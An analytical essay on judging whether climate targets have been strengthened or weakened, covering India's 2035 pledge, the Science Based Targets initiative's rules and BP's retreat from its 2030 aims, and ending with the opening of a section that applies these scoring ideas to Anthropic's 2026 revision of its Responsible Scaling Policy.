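The Center for Global Sustainability at the University of Maryland offers a more independent but less clear-cut estimate. It projects that under current policies India's emissions intensity will fall 40–57% between 2005 and 2035, depending on whether the economy grows at 6% or 8.9% a year. Unlike the tracker's estimate, this one includes forests and land use. The 47% target lies inside the projected range, so India might have to do more than it now plans if growth is slow, while current policies would be enough to meet the target if growth is fast. The center also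 finds that the target allows carbon dioxide emissions to rise 24–71% above 2024 levels.

A cautious government might therefore see 47% as a minimum it can safely promise. Experts quoted in Eco-Business' *India sets new targets to cut emissions intensity* called the targets "cautious and deliberately conservative". Promising conservatively is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a treaty that asks for the highest possible ambition.

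### Which pledges were ahead of policy

India has done this before. *Comparing the Sequence of Climate Change Mitigation Targets and Policies* (Nascimento, den Elzen and colleagues, 2023) covers 25 economies that produce about four-fifths of world emissions. It converts each economy's original and updated 2030 pledges into tonnes and compares them with the emissions expected under policies adopted by June 2022, using the middle of a range from several models. It describes an ideal sequence in which a government sets a target below its projected emissions, adopts policies until it is on course to meet the target, and then sets a tighter one.

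| Outcome | Economies |
|---|---|
| Raised the pledge after policies had caught up with the old one | Argentina, Australia, EU, Japan, South Africa, United Arab Emirates, UK |
| Raised the pledge before policies had caught up with the old one | Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Indonesia, South Korea, US |
| Raised the pledge to a level that policies already met | China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Morocco, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Viet Nam |
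| Did not raise the pledge | Iran, Mexico, Thailand, Türkiye |

The study's headline figure is 11 economies already on course to meet their updated pledges, but this includes Iran and Türkiye, which had not submitted an update. That leaves nine updated pledges. One of these, Mexico's, was looser than the pledge it replaced. Some economies were on course to emit far less than their pledges allowed. Viet Nam's new limit for 2030 was 840 million tonnes, while its policies pointed to 460 million. Morocco and Ethiopia would have dropped out of the group if the study had used their conditional targets.

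India's 2022 update substantially tightened its 2030 limit, from 5.0 to 4.4 billion tonnes, but existing policies already pointed to 3.6 billion. The update therefore passed the test of being stronger than the previous pledge but failed the test of requiring more than existing policies. The 2035 pledge fails both tests because it calls for slower progress than its predecessor and is looser than current policy.

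Brazil's place in the table is questionable. Its 2022 pledge allowed more emissions than the original one, as Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge, but they counted the pledge as raised because its percentage target had gone up. They put Mexico, whose percentage stayed the same while its limit rose, in the last group, and judged by tonnes, Brazil belongs in that group too.

PBL normally replaces any pledge that is looser than current policy with the policy projection. If it took the unconditional 2035 pledges at face value, its estimate of world emissions would be 6.0–6.8 billion tonnes higher, and fully meeting every pledge would produce more emissions than current policies do.

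### How a good record lowers the score

However, scoring pledges against current policies penalizes governments that act early. Suppose two countries each lower their limit from 100 to 90. The first has already passed laws that will bring its emissions down to 85, so its pledge requires nothing new and does not count as stronger. The second has passed no laws and is heading for 110, so its pledge counts as stronger. The first country will probably emit less, and its pledge would have counted if it had submitted it before passing the laws.

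In the study's figures, Canada cut its 2030 limit from 520 to 420 million tonnes while its policies were heading for 720 million, so it was already set to miss the old target. Canada's new pledge still passes the policy test easily, because the test compares a pledge with where current policies are heading, while India's fails. India's 60% capacity target would have looked demanding if the country had installed solar and wind power more slowly. A government that cared about its score would have reason to announce a pledge before passing the laws to meet it, or to promise far more than it intends to do. Nascimento and colleagues recognise this problem, and caution that a country projected to miss its new pledge is not necessarily to blame.

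A low projection does not always reflect good policy, either. Mexico was on course to meet its target partly because better land-cover data had lowered the estimate of its historical emissions, and with it the projection for 2030. The projections also assume that governments will carry out the policies they have adopted, but a new administration can repeal them, as one did in the US after the study appeared.

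Projections can also be badly wrong. Nascimento and colleagues projected that under policies adopted by June 2022, India would emit 3.6 billion tonnes in 2030, but the tracker's current figure for 2023 is already 3.9 billion. Different data and methane conversion factors explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The tracker now projects about 4.5 billion for 2030. It also estimates that India's unchanged 45% target allows 4.8 billion, up from 4.4 billion in the study. India's projected emissions were 18% below its limit in the study and are 7% below it in the tracker's latest figures. India's verdict stayed the same, but a similar revision could reverse a verdict with a smaller margin even if no pledge or policy changed.

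The objection is weaker in India's case than in the invented one, because India knew about its fast construction of clean power when it wrote the pledge. The tracker's critics can fairly say that this construction made the target look weak, but by the tracker's estimates, India could have promised 54% without adopting any new policy. It gave up a chance to make its progress binding, which is a fault in the pledge even if the progress is real.

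A better score would show separately whether the pledge is tighter than the last one at a matched rate, whether it requires more than existing policies, and whether the government is on course to deliver it. Canada's pledge would get a yes on the first two and a no on the third, and India's 2035 pledge would get the reverse.

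## The Science Based Targets initiative: rules for restating, expiring and rewriting targets

The Climate Action Tracker scores national pledges after governments announce them. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) instead publishes rules first, and companies then submit their targets for approval. Companies pay for the check, which SBTi's subsidiary, SBTi Services, carries out. More than 11,600 companies had approved ("validated") targets by August 2026, according to SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026).

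The checkers compare each target with an emissions pathway for either the company's sector or the whole economy. They do not verify the emissions figures the company submits. Under SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Criteria* (2026), the company and any auditor it hires remain responsible for those figures. Anyone who earns fees from approvals also has a reason to be lenient, and the initiative has separated its validation work from its standard-setting.

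### One target worked through

The cross-sector method asks every company for the same yearly cut, measured in tonnes. For targets in line with 1.5°C, the minimum was broadly 4.2% of base-year emissions a year from 2020 to 2030, according to the consultancy 100% Renewables (2026). Suppose a company's own sites and purchased energy caused 100,000 tonnes of emissions in 2020:

- yearly cut: 100,000 × 0.042 = 4,200 tonnes
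- cut over ten years: 42,000 tonnes
- limit in 2030: 58,000 tonnes

The company cuts the same number of tonnes each year. If it instead cut 4.2% of whatever remained, it would still emit about 65,000 tonnes in 2030. It also needs a target for its value chain (scope 3) emissions if they exceed 40% of its total, but that target only has to fit a pathway well below 2°C (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026, *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*).

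Companies that started later still had to make the full cut. A company with a base year of 2025 had five years to cut 42%, or 8.4% a year, and one with a base year of 2026 had four years, or 10.5% a year. By the same arithmetic, a small Armenian packaging company in SBTi's *Target Dashboard*, the public list of approved targets, promises a 50.4% cut by 2032 from a 2024 base year, which equals twelve years of 4.2% annual cuts made in eight years.

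This rule stopped companies from gaining by delay, but it disadvantaged those that had already made cuts. If the invented company had cut its emissions to 79,000 tonnes by 2025 and then used that year as its base year, its limit for 2030 would have been about 46,000 tonnes instead of 58,000. Similarly, Intel told reporters in January 2024 that it stayed out of the initiative partly because the standards gave no credit for past reductions, according to Trellis' *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024).

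In April 2026 the initiative changed its target calculation, which lowered the minimum cut for companies with recent base years. It had accepted that the old rates could be steeper than net zero by 2050 requires. Its Technical Council, which approves technical decisions, treated the change as urgent, and none of the standard's criteria changed, according to Green Earth's *SBTi updates target setting method to reflect new net zero standard*. The initiative's version history lists the revision as "non-substantive", a term that SBTi's *What’s new* (2025) had used seven months earlier for edits that do not alter the standard's level of ambition. That label hardly fits a change that lowers the minimum cut, and a scorer who compared the criteria line by line would have missed the change.

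### When a company has to restate its target

Companies buy and sell factories, so a target can become easier or harder to meet without any change in how much anyone emits. SBTi lists the changes that should lead a company to recalculate its target:

- a merger, acquisition, sale or outsourcing
- a significant correction to the base-year figures, or to projections used to set the target
- a significant change in the emissions that the company leaves out
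- growth of scope 3 to 40% or more of total emissions

Version 1.1 of SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2023) made this a requirement rather than a recommendation, but the version history lists that revision as non-substantive too.

Under SBTi's *Mandatory Five-Year Review Form*, a company must recalculate its base year if its total base-year emissions change by 5% or more, and must recalculate its target if the emissions covered by the target change by that much. If the target then no longer meets the criteria, the company must resubmit it under the latest criteria.

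Suppose the invented company sells a plant that emitted 20,000 tonnes in 2020, and the buyer keeps running it. Without recalculation, the sale alone would deliver nearly half of the promised 42,000-tonne cut. Recalculation lowers base-year emissions to 80,000 tonnes and the 2030 limit to 46,400, so the company must still cut 33,600 tonnes at the sites it kept. Buying a plant of the same size would raise the limit to 69,600 tonnes.

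The company keeps its percentage and applies it to a new base, as Brazil did in 2020. That works when the company sells a plant, because the plant's emissions disappear from both the base year and the target year. The method is riskier when the company corrects an estimate. If it finds that it emitted 110,000 tonnes in 2020, and the error affected only that year, its target allows 5,800 more tonnes in 2030.

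The 5% threshold spares companies from restating their targets after every small deal, but it can miss cases where a target has weakened. The company could sell sites that produced 4.9% of its base-year emissions and cut its total by 4,900 tonnes, more than a year's required cut, without restating its target. Mexico's loosening of 1.8% in 2020 would have fallen well below the threshold.

### The five-year review

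Since 2019 the initiative has also required a review of each approved target every five years. In *Forging the Next Chapter*, Smith (2025), who manages SBTi Services, gives the example of a company whose targets the initiative published in March 2021. The company's review starts at the end of March 2026. It can keep its targets if they still meet the criteria. Otherwise it has until the end of March 2027 to submit new ones, and if it misses that date, the initiative changes the company's status on the dashboard.

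The company has to meet the criteria in force at the time of the review, even if they have changed since its target was approved. Its progress toward the target does not affect the result, according to ESG Post's *SBTi issues guidance for mandatory five-year climate target reviews*. A company with rising emissions can pass if its target is still strict enough, and one that is ahead of schedule can fail because the criteria have tightened.

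In August 2026 the initiative eased the procedure after feedback from the first companies to go through it. A company's status can now change only at the end of the twelve months, whereas the earlier guidance allowed a change halfway through. Companies that plan to use a forthcoming standard can ask for up to 18 more months if they show they are preparing for it. In Smith's example, that would extend the deadline to September 2028, in the company's target year, so a target that failed its review could stay in place almost until it was due to be met. Just over 300 companies were due for review by the end of 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly the initiative will apply the rule.

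### Companies that missed the deadline

Under SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022), a company that signs a letter committing to set a target has 24 months to submit one. Until 2023, the initiative deleted from its dashboard any company that missed the deadline, which hid the missed commitment. It now marks these companies "Commitment Removed". SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023) defended the label as a "major disincentive" to committing without acting. Companies that withdrew before the policy took effect on 31 January 2023 could still leave the dashboard without the label.

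The best-known removals came on 7 March 2024, at the end of a campaign called Business Ambition for 1.5°C, which 1,045 companies had joined between 2019 and 2021. SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024) covers 971 of them:

- 818 had set a target of some kind or were having one checked
- 284 had lost a commitment
- 351 of the 590 that had promised a net-zero target had set one or were having it checked, which leaves 239 that had not

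The first two groups overlap because a company could lose its net-zero commitment while holding an approved near-term target, as about 60% of the 239 did. Only 153 of the 971 companies (16%) had no target approved or under review. The real failure rate was probably a little higher, because the initiative left out some companies that withdrew quietly during the six-month grace period after the new policy took effect.

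Microsoft, Walmart, Procter & Gamble and Unilever were among the 239. Microsoft told Trellis that its goals had not changed and that it still had an approved near-term target. Procter & Gamble also pointed to its approved near-term targets, and Walmart was finishing an analysis of its scope 3 emissions. Unilever blamed a difference between the initiative's definition of net zero and that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and said it had submitted an updated plan. In a survey of all the campaign's companies, 54% of those that answered named scope 3 as a barrier to net-zero targets.

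Some companies objected that the initiative had changed the rules, and one complained that it had done so "during the game". The initiative published its net-zero standard in October 2021, when the campaign was almost over, so many companies had promised to meet a standard that did not yet exist. Submissions also had to satisfy the latest criteria, whatever the date of the commitment. Companies that depend on farming or forestry faced new land-use rules in September 2022, according to edie's *Why are businesses struggling to verify their science-based net-zero targets?*.

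The initiative replied that retailers, many of which were affected by the land-use rules, had some of the highest rates of setting targets. It had also started the 24-month period for net-zero commitments only when it began checking targets against the new standard. But it agreed that it should give more notice of changes.

An expired commitment is therefore weak evidence of backsliding. The company promised to set a target and missed the deadline, so the commitment contains no earlier limit to compare with a new one. A scorer should record the missed deadline alongside any target the company still has. As soon as the initiative approves a late target, it replaces "Commitment Removed" with "Targets Set" on the dashboard, which makes the company look as if it had been on time.

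At the end of 2025, 2,589 companies had a commitment but no approved target, according to SBTi's *Trend Tracker 2025* (2026). *Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard* (Frerichs, 2026) describes new labels that the initiative scheduled for 24 September 2026. "Commitment Removed" remains one of three main categories, and the initiative planned to add more detail on each company's status and the reasons for it.

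### The dispute over carbon credits

A company that buys a carbon credit pays someone else to avoid or absorb a tonne of emissions. The initiative had never let companies count these tonnes towards their targets. On 9 April 2024 its board said it intended to let companies use certificates, including carbon credits, against scope 3 emissions. Staff protested that the board had bypassed the initiative's procedures, and within days the board clarified that the existing rules still applied.

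On the day of the announcement, NewClimate Institute, which co-runs the Climate Action Tracker, published *Slow improvement in companies’ climate targets threatened by potential new offsetting loophole* (2024). It found that 51 of the world's largest companies were promising to cut emissions by an average of 30% by 2030, against the 43% needed for 1.5°C, and warned that looser rules on credits could cancel even that. The sustainability consultancy BSR argued in *1.5°C Targets* that the affair had called the initiative's governance into question and that the initiative would have to rebuild trust.

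Under SBTi's *Procedure for Development of Standards V1.0*, a rule becomes official only after technical approval and formal adoption by the board. The 2024 announcement had neither, so a scorer should record it as no change, despite the concern it caused. SBTi then reviewed the evidence and in March 2025 reported "limited consensus" on whether certificates can support claims about emissions, a finding that Hans and Mooldijk cite.

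The new standard, published in June 2026, keeps the ban on meeting targets with offsets. SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* describes carbon credits as "a complement and not a substitute" for cuts, and companies that buy them can earn separate, voluntary recognition. But where companies cannot cut emissions directly, the standard lets them use other certificates, such as one showing that somebody produced a tonne of low-carbon material, even if the certificate's buyer never received that material. Companies must keep the resulting claims separate from claims of real reductions. Hans and Mooldijk consider the evidence for this approach thin.

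### Version 2.0

The initiative consulted on two drafts, in March and November 2025, and its board adopted version 2.0 on 21 May 2026. According to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), 42% of the sections are entirely new, and the restructuring makes it infeasible to compare the old and new versions criterion by criterion. Scorers can still compare what each version requires on a given point.

| Requirement | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 | Direction |
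|---|---|---|---|
| Net-zero target | Mandatory | Optional | Looser |
| Long-term scope 3 target | Mandatory | Optional | Looser |
| Emissions left over at net zero | At most 5–10% for most sectors | No maximum | Looser |
| Transition plan approved by the board | None | Mandatory | Stricter |
| Outside assurance of large companies' data | None | Mandatory | Stricter |
| Assessment of progress when the target ends | None | Mandatory | Stricter |

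The change in the first row mostly removes a requirement that few companies had taken on, although it looks like the biggest retreat. The requirement applied to the more demanding of two routes, setting a net-zero target. Companies could always choose near-term targets alone, under separate criteria that version 2.0 also replaces. At the end of 2025, only 2,325 of the 9,764 companies with approved targets had one for net zero.

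Scope 3 targets are harder to judge. Companies can now promise to cut emissions, to buy from suppliers that are making the transition, or to change particular activities, and the standard treats these options as equivalent. Some companies can get permission to exclude emissions from customers' use of their products. Hans and Mooldijk warn that two similar companies could set targets that outsiders cannot compare.

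They also regret that the initiative dropped mandatory hourly matching, which would have required large users to buy clean electricity generated in the same hours as they used power. The November 2025 draft included this requirement, but version 1.3.1 did not. The omission weakens the rules only in comparison with that draft, which never took effect. The final text is slightly stricter than the old standard, since large users must now report how much of their electricity they match by the hour.

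The new treatment of base years could matter more than any of these. Every target now lasts five years and starts from the most recent full data. Suppose the invented company misses its 2030 limit of 58,000 tonnes and emits 70,000. If it then sets a new target on a straight line to zero in 2050, it must cut 3,500 tonnes a year, compared with 2,900 if it had met the limit. But its 2035 limit would be 52,500 tonnes instead of 43,500, so missing the first target would let it emit 9,000 more tonnes that year. Scorers can catch this by comparing the new limit with the path the old target implied, as well as with current emissions.

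The initiative accepts that companies will miss targets. It expects them to make their "best efforts", explain what stood in the way and set new targets. ESG Today's *SBTi Releases Finalized New Corporate Net Zero Standard* quotes the initiative as saying that companies that do this can stay in the system. Keeping them has a practical advantage over expelling them, because a company that has left no longer reports to anyone. Hans and Mooldijk fear that this policy will turn the initiative into a campaign to recruit companies, when it should single out the best ones.

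### Old approvals under new rules

A new version of the standard does not cancel earlier approvals. Companies can submit targets under the old version or version 2.0 from early 2027 until 31 January 2028. After that, new submissions must use version 2.0. If the five-year review continues to apply to older targets, a company that gets approval under the old rules in January 2028 will not face a review until 2033.

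In the meantime, companies with the same emissions can hold approvals that required different things of them. An earlier change had the same result. In June 2019 most of the 315 approved targets were in line with 2°C or well below 2°C, and the initiative later made 1.5°C the norm, so a company with one of those approved targets could fall short of the new norm without changing its target. The April 2026 revision had the opposite effect. A company with a 2025 base year that proposed a cut of slightly less than 42% could fail in March and pass in May.

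Readers therefore cannot tell from the growing number of approved targets whether corporate ambition is rising. A fair comparison would state which version of the initiative's rules each company passed and test its old and new targets under the same version. The Climate Action Tracker made this kind of comparison when it rated two Brazilian pledges under both of its methods.

Critics also object that approval is a poor guide to a target's quality, even under a single version of the standard. The fast-fashion company Shein won approval for its 2030 and 2050 targets under the old standard, which put it in the same class as H&M, although Hans and Mooldijk see substantial differences in the integrity of the two companies' plans. In a 2022 study quoted by S&P Global, NewClimate accused the initiative of lending credibility to "low-quality and misleading targets". The initiative has partly addressed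 these criticisms by requiring transition plans and a check on progress, and in *Intent to integrity*, Hans (2026) credits version 2.0 with raising the minimum requirements. However, companies that go well beyond those requirements still get the same approval as those that barely meet them.

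## BP 2020 to 2025: one target cut back and then dropped

The SBTi's five-year review compares a company's target with the latest criteria, not with its earlier promises. For BP, the British oil and gas company, the comparison with earlier promises matters most. BP published its 2030 climate aims in August 2020. According to TerraDaily, its emissions target was one of the most ambitious in the industry at the time. BP tightened one 2030 aim in 2022 and loosened another in 2023. In 2025 it loosened two and dropped one. It kept its ambition of net zero by 2050 throughout.

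### The aims side by side

The 2020 figures below come from BP's *Form 6-K* (2020), a press release filed with the US securities regulator, and most of the next set come from a similar filing, BP (2023). The 2025 figures come from BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) and *Our net zero ambition and aims* (2025), which also reproduces older versions of the aims.

| Plan for 2030, compared with 2019 | August 2020 | February 2023 | February 2025 |
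|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas output, million barrels a day (2.6 in 2019) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3–2.5 |
| Emissions from burning that oil and gas | 35–40% lower | 20–30% lower | No aim |
| Emissions from BP's own operations | 30–35% lower | 50% lower | 45–50% lower |
| Emissions per unit of energy sold | Over 15% lower | 15–20% lower | 8–10% lower |

BP has not changed the 2025 aims since. Its sustainability report for 2025 repeats both remaining figures, according to GreenTech Lead's *BP Sustainability Report 2025*.

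The aim that BP cut back and then dropped covered about 361 million tonnes of emissions in 2019, against about 55 million from its own operations. BP calculates the larger figure by assuming that somebody burns everything it produces, so these emissions rise and fall with output. In tonnes, the plans for 2030 were:

- August 2020: 217–235 million
- February 2023: 253–289 million
- February 2025: no aim, but planned output implies roughly 319–347 million

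The last line is an estimate that scales 2019 emissions by planned output. The same method gives 208 million tonnes for the 2020 plan and 278 million for the 2023 plan, both close to BP's own aims, so it is probably accurate enough for this purpose. On this estimate, BP's 2025 plans imply emissions over 100 million tonnes a year higher than its original aim allowed.

The 2023 revision was larger than the percentages suggest, because BP had already made part of the cut. Argus Media reported that these emissions were 307 million tonnes in 2022, 15% below 2019. BP still had to cut at least 72 million tonnes by 2030 under the original aim, but 18 million under the revised one. BP also lowered its target for 2025 from a 20% cut to 10–15%, which its 2022 emissions already met.

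A scorer who counted aims would get a milder result, because one was tighter in 2025 than in 2020, one was looser and one had been dropped. But BP tightened the operations aim by only 8–11 million tonnes in 2022, and loosened it by up to 3 million tonnes in 2025.

The aim for energy sold is harder to compare because BP widened it in 2022 to include fuel it trades. The aim also applies to emissions per unit of energy, so BP can meet it while selling more oil. Since February 2025, none of BP's climate aims has limited the total emissions from the fuel it produces.

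BP also changed its wording. In 2023 it aimed for net zero operations by 2050 without conditions. The 2025 version adds "enabled by supportive government policies", and the aim for energy sold also depends on "the decarbonization of energy demand". These conditions are vaguer than Mexico's four, but they likewise make the pledge partly conditional.

BP pointed out in 2023 that its reported output in 2022 was about 40% below its 2019 total. The drop came largely from leaving Rosneft, the Russian oil company in which BP held a stake. A scorer could mistake it for meeting the original 2030 plan eight years early, but BP's 2030 plans had always excluded Rosneft.

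The other is asset sales. BP planned to shrink output partly through "active portfolio management", and in 2023 it explained that it would keep some oil and gas assets longer than it had expected. As with the sold plant in the SBTi example, selling an asset lowers the seller's emissions but not the world's. BP had counted such sales as progress before, and Argus Media reported its explanation that they accounted for most of the fall in its operational emissions since 2019. The 2020 aim was therefore worth less to the climate than its tonnes suggest, and the retreat from it probably did less harm, although BP still promised less each time.

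### BP's reasons and the investors' response

In 2020 BP's chairman, Helge Lund, justified the plan by pointing to a shift in energy markets towards low carbon. When BP cut the target back in 2023, it cited the pandemic and Russia's attack on Ukraine, which had made governments and customers worry more about secure and affordable energy. BP also gave a commercial reason in the same filing. It had raised its assumed oil price from $60 to $70 a barrel and expected its extra oil and gas investment to add $3–4 billion to yearly earnings in 2030. Bernard Looney was chief executive for both announcements, so a change of leadership does not explain the first cutback.

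By 2025, BP's stated purpose was to increase cash flow and returns. Murray Auchincloss, Looney's successor, told investors that demand for oil and gas was stronger, and the energy transition slower, than BP would have expected five years earlier, according to BOE Report (2025). BP raised oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year and cut planned spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year.

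Those are reasons for wanting a looser target, and some are sound. A scorer can record them, but they don't affect whether the target became stronger or weaker.

Investors were unhappy with both strategies. According to Fortune, the 2020 plan never impressed them, partly because profit margins in wind and solar weakened and drivers switched to electric cars more slowly than expected. At BP's *2025 annual general meeting* (2025), Auchincloss acknowledged a gap between BP's market value and its competitors', and promised to close it. BP's shares were down 1.7% on the afternoon of the 2025 announcement, according to TerraDaily, but the company also lowered its expected share buybacks that day, so the fall is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the climate aims.

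Follow This, a campaign group that files climate resolutions at oil companies, objected to the retreat itself. Its *BP abandons transition strategy before making a serious effort* accused Looney of announcing radical change while continuing business as usual. In Net Zero Investor's *BP's transition strategy challenged*, the group's founder, Mark van Baal, blamed shareholders, saying that oil companies raised their ambitions as votes for the group's resolutions grew and lowered them when the votes fell after 2021. The timing roughly fits, but BP tightened its operations aim in February 2022. The oil price also rose over the same period, which would have given BP a reason to pump more whatever the votes.

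### What the scorecards recorded

Several organisations score companies' climate plans, and most of their scores would not have told a reader that BP had weakened its aims.

| Scorecard | What it scores | Earlier aim on record? | Weakening visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition Pathway Initiative, Management Quality | Whether BP has targets, oversight and plans | No | No |
| Transition Pathway Initiative, 2026 transition plans | Plans for 2030, with output compared with 2024 | No | No |
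| Climate Action 100+ benchmark | Mostly what BP discloses | Last year's result only | Briefly, if at all |
| Net Zero Tracker | Features of the net zero target | No | No |
| World Benchmarking Alliance, 2023 | Targets and performance since the last assessment | Yes | Yes |

The Transition Pathway Initiative is a research programme for investors, with its academic centre at the London School of Economics. Its *Management Quality* places companies on levels from 0 to 5 using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has set long-term quantitative targets and whether it reports its scope 3 emissions. A company that halves a target still has one, so its answer to the question about targets stays "yes". In June 2026, more than a year after the reset, BP was at level 5, the highest level.

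In an early briefing, the Transition Pathway Initiative treated high Management Quality as a lead indicator of better emissions performance at European oil companies. BP's record is a reason to doubt that.

The initiative also plots each company's emissions intensity against climate pathways. BP halved its aim for energy sold, which should raise its projected line, but a reader would need the older chart to notice the change. The analysts caution that warming depends on total emissions, not intensity.

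A newer assessment, *Transition Planning 2026* (Modirzadeh, Davies and colleagues, 2026), compares 16 oil and gas companies' plans for 2030 with their output in 2024. It lists BP as "maintaining" production, at 2.4 million barrels a day in both years. Five other companies in the same table plan to grow, by up to 26%, so BP looks like the most restrained of the six. But BP's output in 2030 would be 60% higher than the 1.5 million barrels a day it planned in 2020. Using 2024 as the baseline is sensible for judging where the industry is heading, but it leaves BP's abandoned plan out of the comparison.

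Climate Action 100+, an investor initiative that presses large emitters to act, marks companies "yes", "partial" or "no" on many metrics. According to its *CA100+ Net Zero Company Benchmark Framework Assessments*, the metrics mainly evaluate whether companies' disclosures are adequate. Arrows show whether a result has moved since the previous year, but assessors can mark the change "not applicable" when a method or data provider changes.

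An arrow can miss a weakening if the company still meets the metric after loosening its target, or if it had already failed the metric. The arrow shows change over one year, so both assessments compared in the 2026 edition probably date from after BP's reset. The Transition Pathway Initiative supplies much of the benchmark, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. The benchmark also draws on a separate analysis of oil companies' investment plans, which is more likely to reflect BP's shift of money back to oil and gas.

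The Net Zero Tracker is a database of net zero targets set by governments and companies. Its entry *bp* records the target year, the type of interim target, which emissions the target covers and how far the company relies on offsets. It has no field for an earlier target. As of February 2026, the entry had last been updated on 23 June 2023, 20 months before the reset. An update might have changed the field for scope 3 coverage, but the entry would still have shown a net zero target for 2050. That is accurate but does not show what happened to the aims for 2030.

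NewClimate Institute's Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor rates companies separately for transparency (how much they disclose about their plans) and integrity (how good the plans are). Separate ratings would be useful for BP because a single grade would not show whether the company had become less open, weakened its plan, or both. In 2023 BP was open about weakening its plan, printing the old and new figures in one sentence. In 2025 it was less open and weakened the plan further. But each rating describes a plan at one time, so a reader would have to compare two editions to see the change.

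Only one scorecard in the table shows the change explicitly. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2023), a nonprofit that ranks companies, listed BP's aim as a 20–30% cut, noted that the previous aim was 35–40%, and marked the module "Worsens". On the same scorecard, it answered "Yes" to whether BP has a net zero target. A reader who saw only that answer would have learned as little as from the Net Zero Tracker. The Alliance could report the change because its assessors had kept the old number and their form had a column for the direction of change.

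### How BP retired the aim

BP disclosed the 2025 change, but a reader had to look for it. On 22 February, BP's website still listed net zero aims for operations, production and energy sold. The press release of 26 February announced "five refreshed sustainability aims", none of them for production. In a footnote, BP retired all the targets of its previous strategy, including all those first announced on 4 August 2020. Its new statement of aims gives the old and new figures for operations and energy sold but does not name the production aim, which appears in the 2023 version further down the page.

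The footnote also covered targets other than emissions. In 2020 BP had aimed to develop about 50 gigawatts of renewable power and install over 70,000 electric vehicle charging points by 2030. By 2023 it had raised the charging target to over 100,000. Modirzadeh and colleagues now list BP among the companies with no quantified 2030 target for supplying low-carbon energy or related services. They also credit BP, which had just cut its spending on such businesses, as one of only four companies that disclose both current and planned spending on them.

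### Targets that expired in 2020

BP is large enough for newspapers to notice when it abandons a target. Most companies are not. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020:

- 88 missed the target (about 8.5%, which the paper rounds to 9%)
- 320 had targets that disappeared (31%)
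- the other 633, or 61%, met it

A tracker that counted only known results would find that 633 of 721 companies, or 88%, met their targets. If every company whose target vanished had missed it, the success rate would be 61%. The true rate is probably between the two, since a company might lose track of a target after a merger or a change of management. But companies have little reason to stay quiet about a target they have met.

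For example, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found that Finnair, the Finnish airline, had left its 2020 target out of that year's financial statements. Finnair had set two new targets, to halve its emissions by roughly 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. A reader of those statements would have seen these ambitious targets but no account of what happened to the old one.

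Of the 88 companies that openly missed their targets, only three received any media coverage for it. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, and no significant change in the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals on the environment. The tone of coverage and environmental ratings had both improved significantly when companies first announced these targets.

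The absence of a reaction to missed targets is weaker evidence than the improvement, because a sample of 88 companies could hide a modest effect. Some investors may also have expected the misses. Still, 85 of the 88 misses went unreported, which made a market reaction unlikely. A company therefore gains by announcing a target and loses little by missing it. NewClimate Institute similarly objects in *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* that the present system "rewards ambition over action".

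### How far the retreat has spread

Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) says net zero has entered a "more contested phase". Counting net zero targets is a poor way to measure this change, because BP still has one.

Of the 16 oil companies that Modirzadeh and colleagues assessed, 11 publish output plans for 2030. Together, those plans would raise the 11 companies' oil and gas output to 14% above its 2024 level. The International Energy Agency expects world demand to grow by 5.9% over the same period if governments keep their current policies. TotalEnergies, the French oil company, had the highest score in the assessment, meeting 56% of the indicators. After the scores came out in March 2026, it removed several long-term climate commitments, including its scope 3 target. Modirzadeh and colleagues report this in footnotes but have not changed the score.

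Van Baal says Shell has also lowered its targets. Net Zero Investor reports that three of the largest shareholders, BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, are scaling back their own climate commitments.

### Scoring a target that is gone

A scorer should keep a company's old target on record and treat dropping it as a weakening. The record should include the original figure, the base year, the emissions covered and the date. Without these details, the scorer has nothing to compare, and a company that dropped its target looks the same as one that never had one.

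The scorer should record the change when it happens rather than wait for the target year. Jiang and colleagues could find targets that had disappeared only after 2020 had passed. BP dropped its 2030 aim nearly five years early, and few readers will remember it by then. The scorer can set the new level from what the company's own plans imply, as with the abandoned American pledge. BP still publishes its planned output, so this takes one multiplication.

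A new target cancels an old one only if it covers the same emissions and is at least as strict for the same year. BP's aim for the energy it sells fails this test because it doesn't limit tonnes of emissions. Finnair's 2025 and 2045 targets fail because they are for later years than the old target.

Like any comparison with a previous pledge, this rule is easier on companies that started with weak pledges. ExxonMobil plans to raise its output by 25% between 2024 and 2030, but it would not be marked as backsliding if it had never promised a cut. BP would be, even though it plans to hold its output steady. As with countries, the remedy is to publish how ambitious each plan is alongside whether it has become stronger or weaker, and to keep the old target on record.

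Scorers should also give some credit for candour, because a company that drops a target it no longer means to meet is more honest than one that keeps it for show. A score that penalised only dropped targets would encourage companies to keep targets they don't intend to meet. Scorers can avoid this by checking the remaining targets against the company's output and spending plans, and by noting whether the company named the target it was dropping. BP named its production aim when it loosened it in 2023, but not when it dropped it in 2025. BP's entry should show both changes alongside the 2020 figure.

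## Anthropic 2026: its Responsible Scaling Policy scored by the climate rules

BP kept its 2050 ambition but dropped the 2030 aim that supported it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did something similar in February 2026. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in September 2023, but removed the central promise to stop training or releasing models whenever it could not make them safe enough. Safety frameworks have no common unit like tonnes of emissions, so a scorer can often tell whether a change made a framework stronger or weaker, but not by how much.

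### What Anthropic removed and what it added

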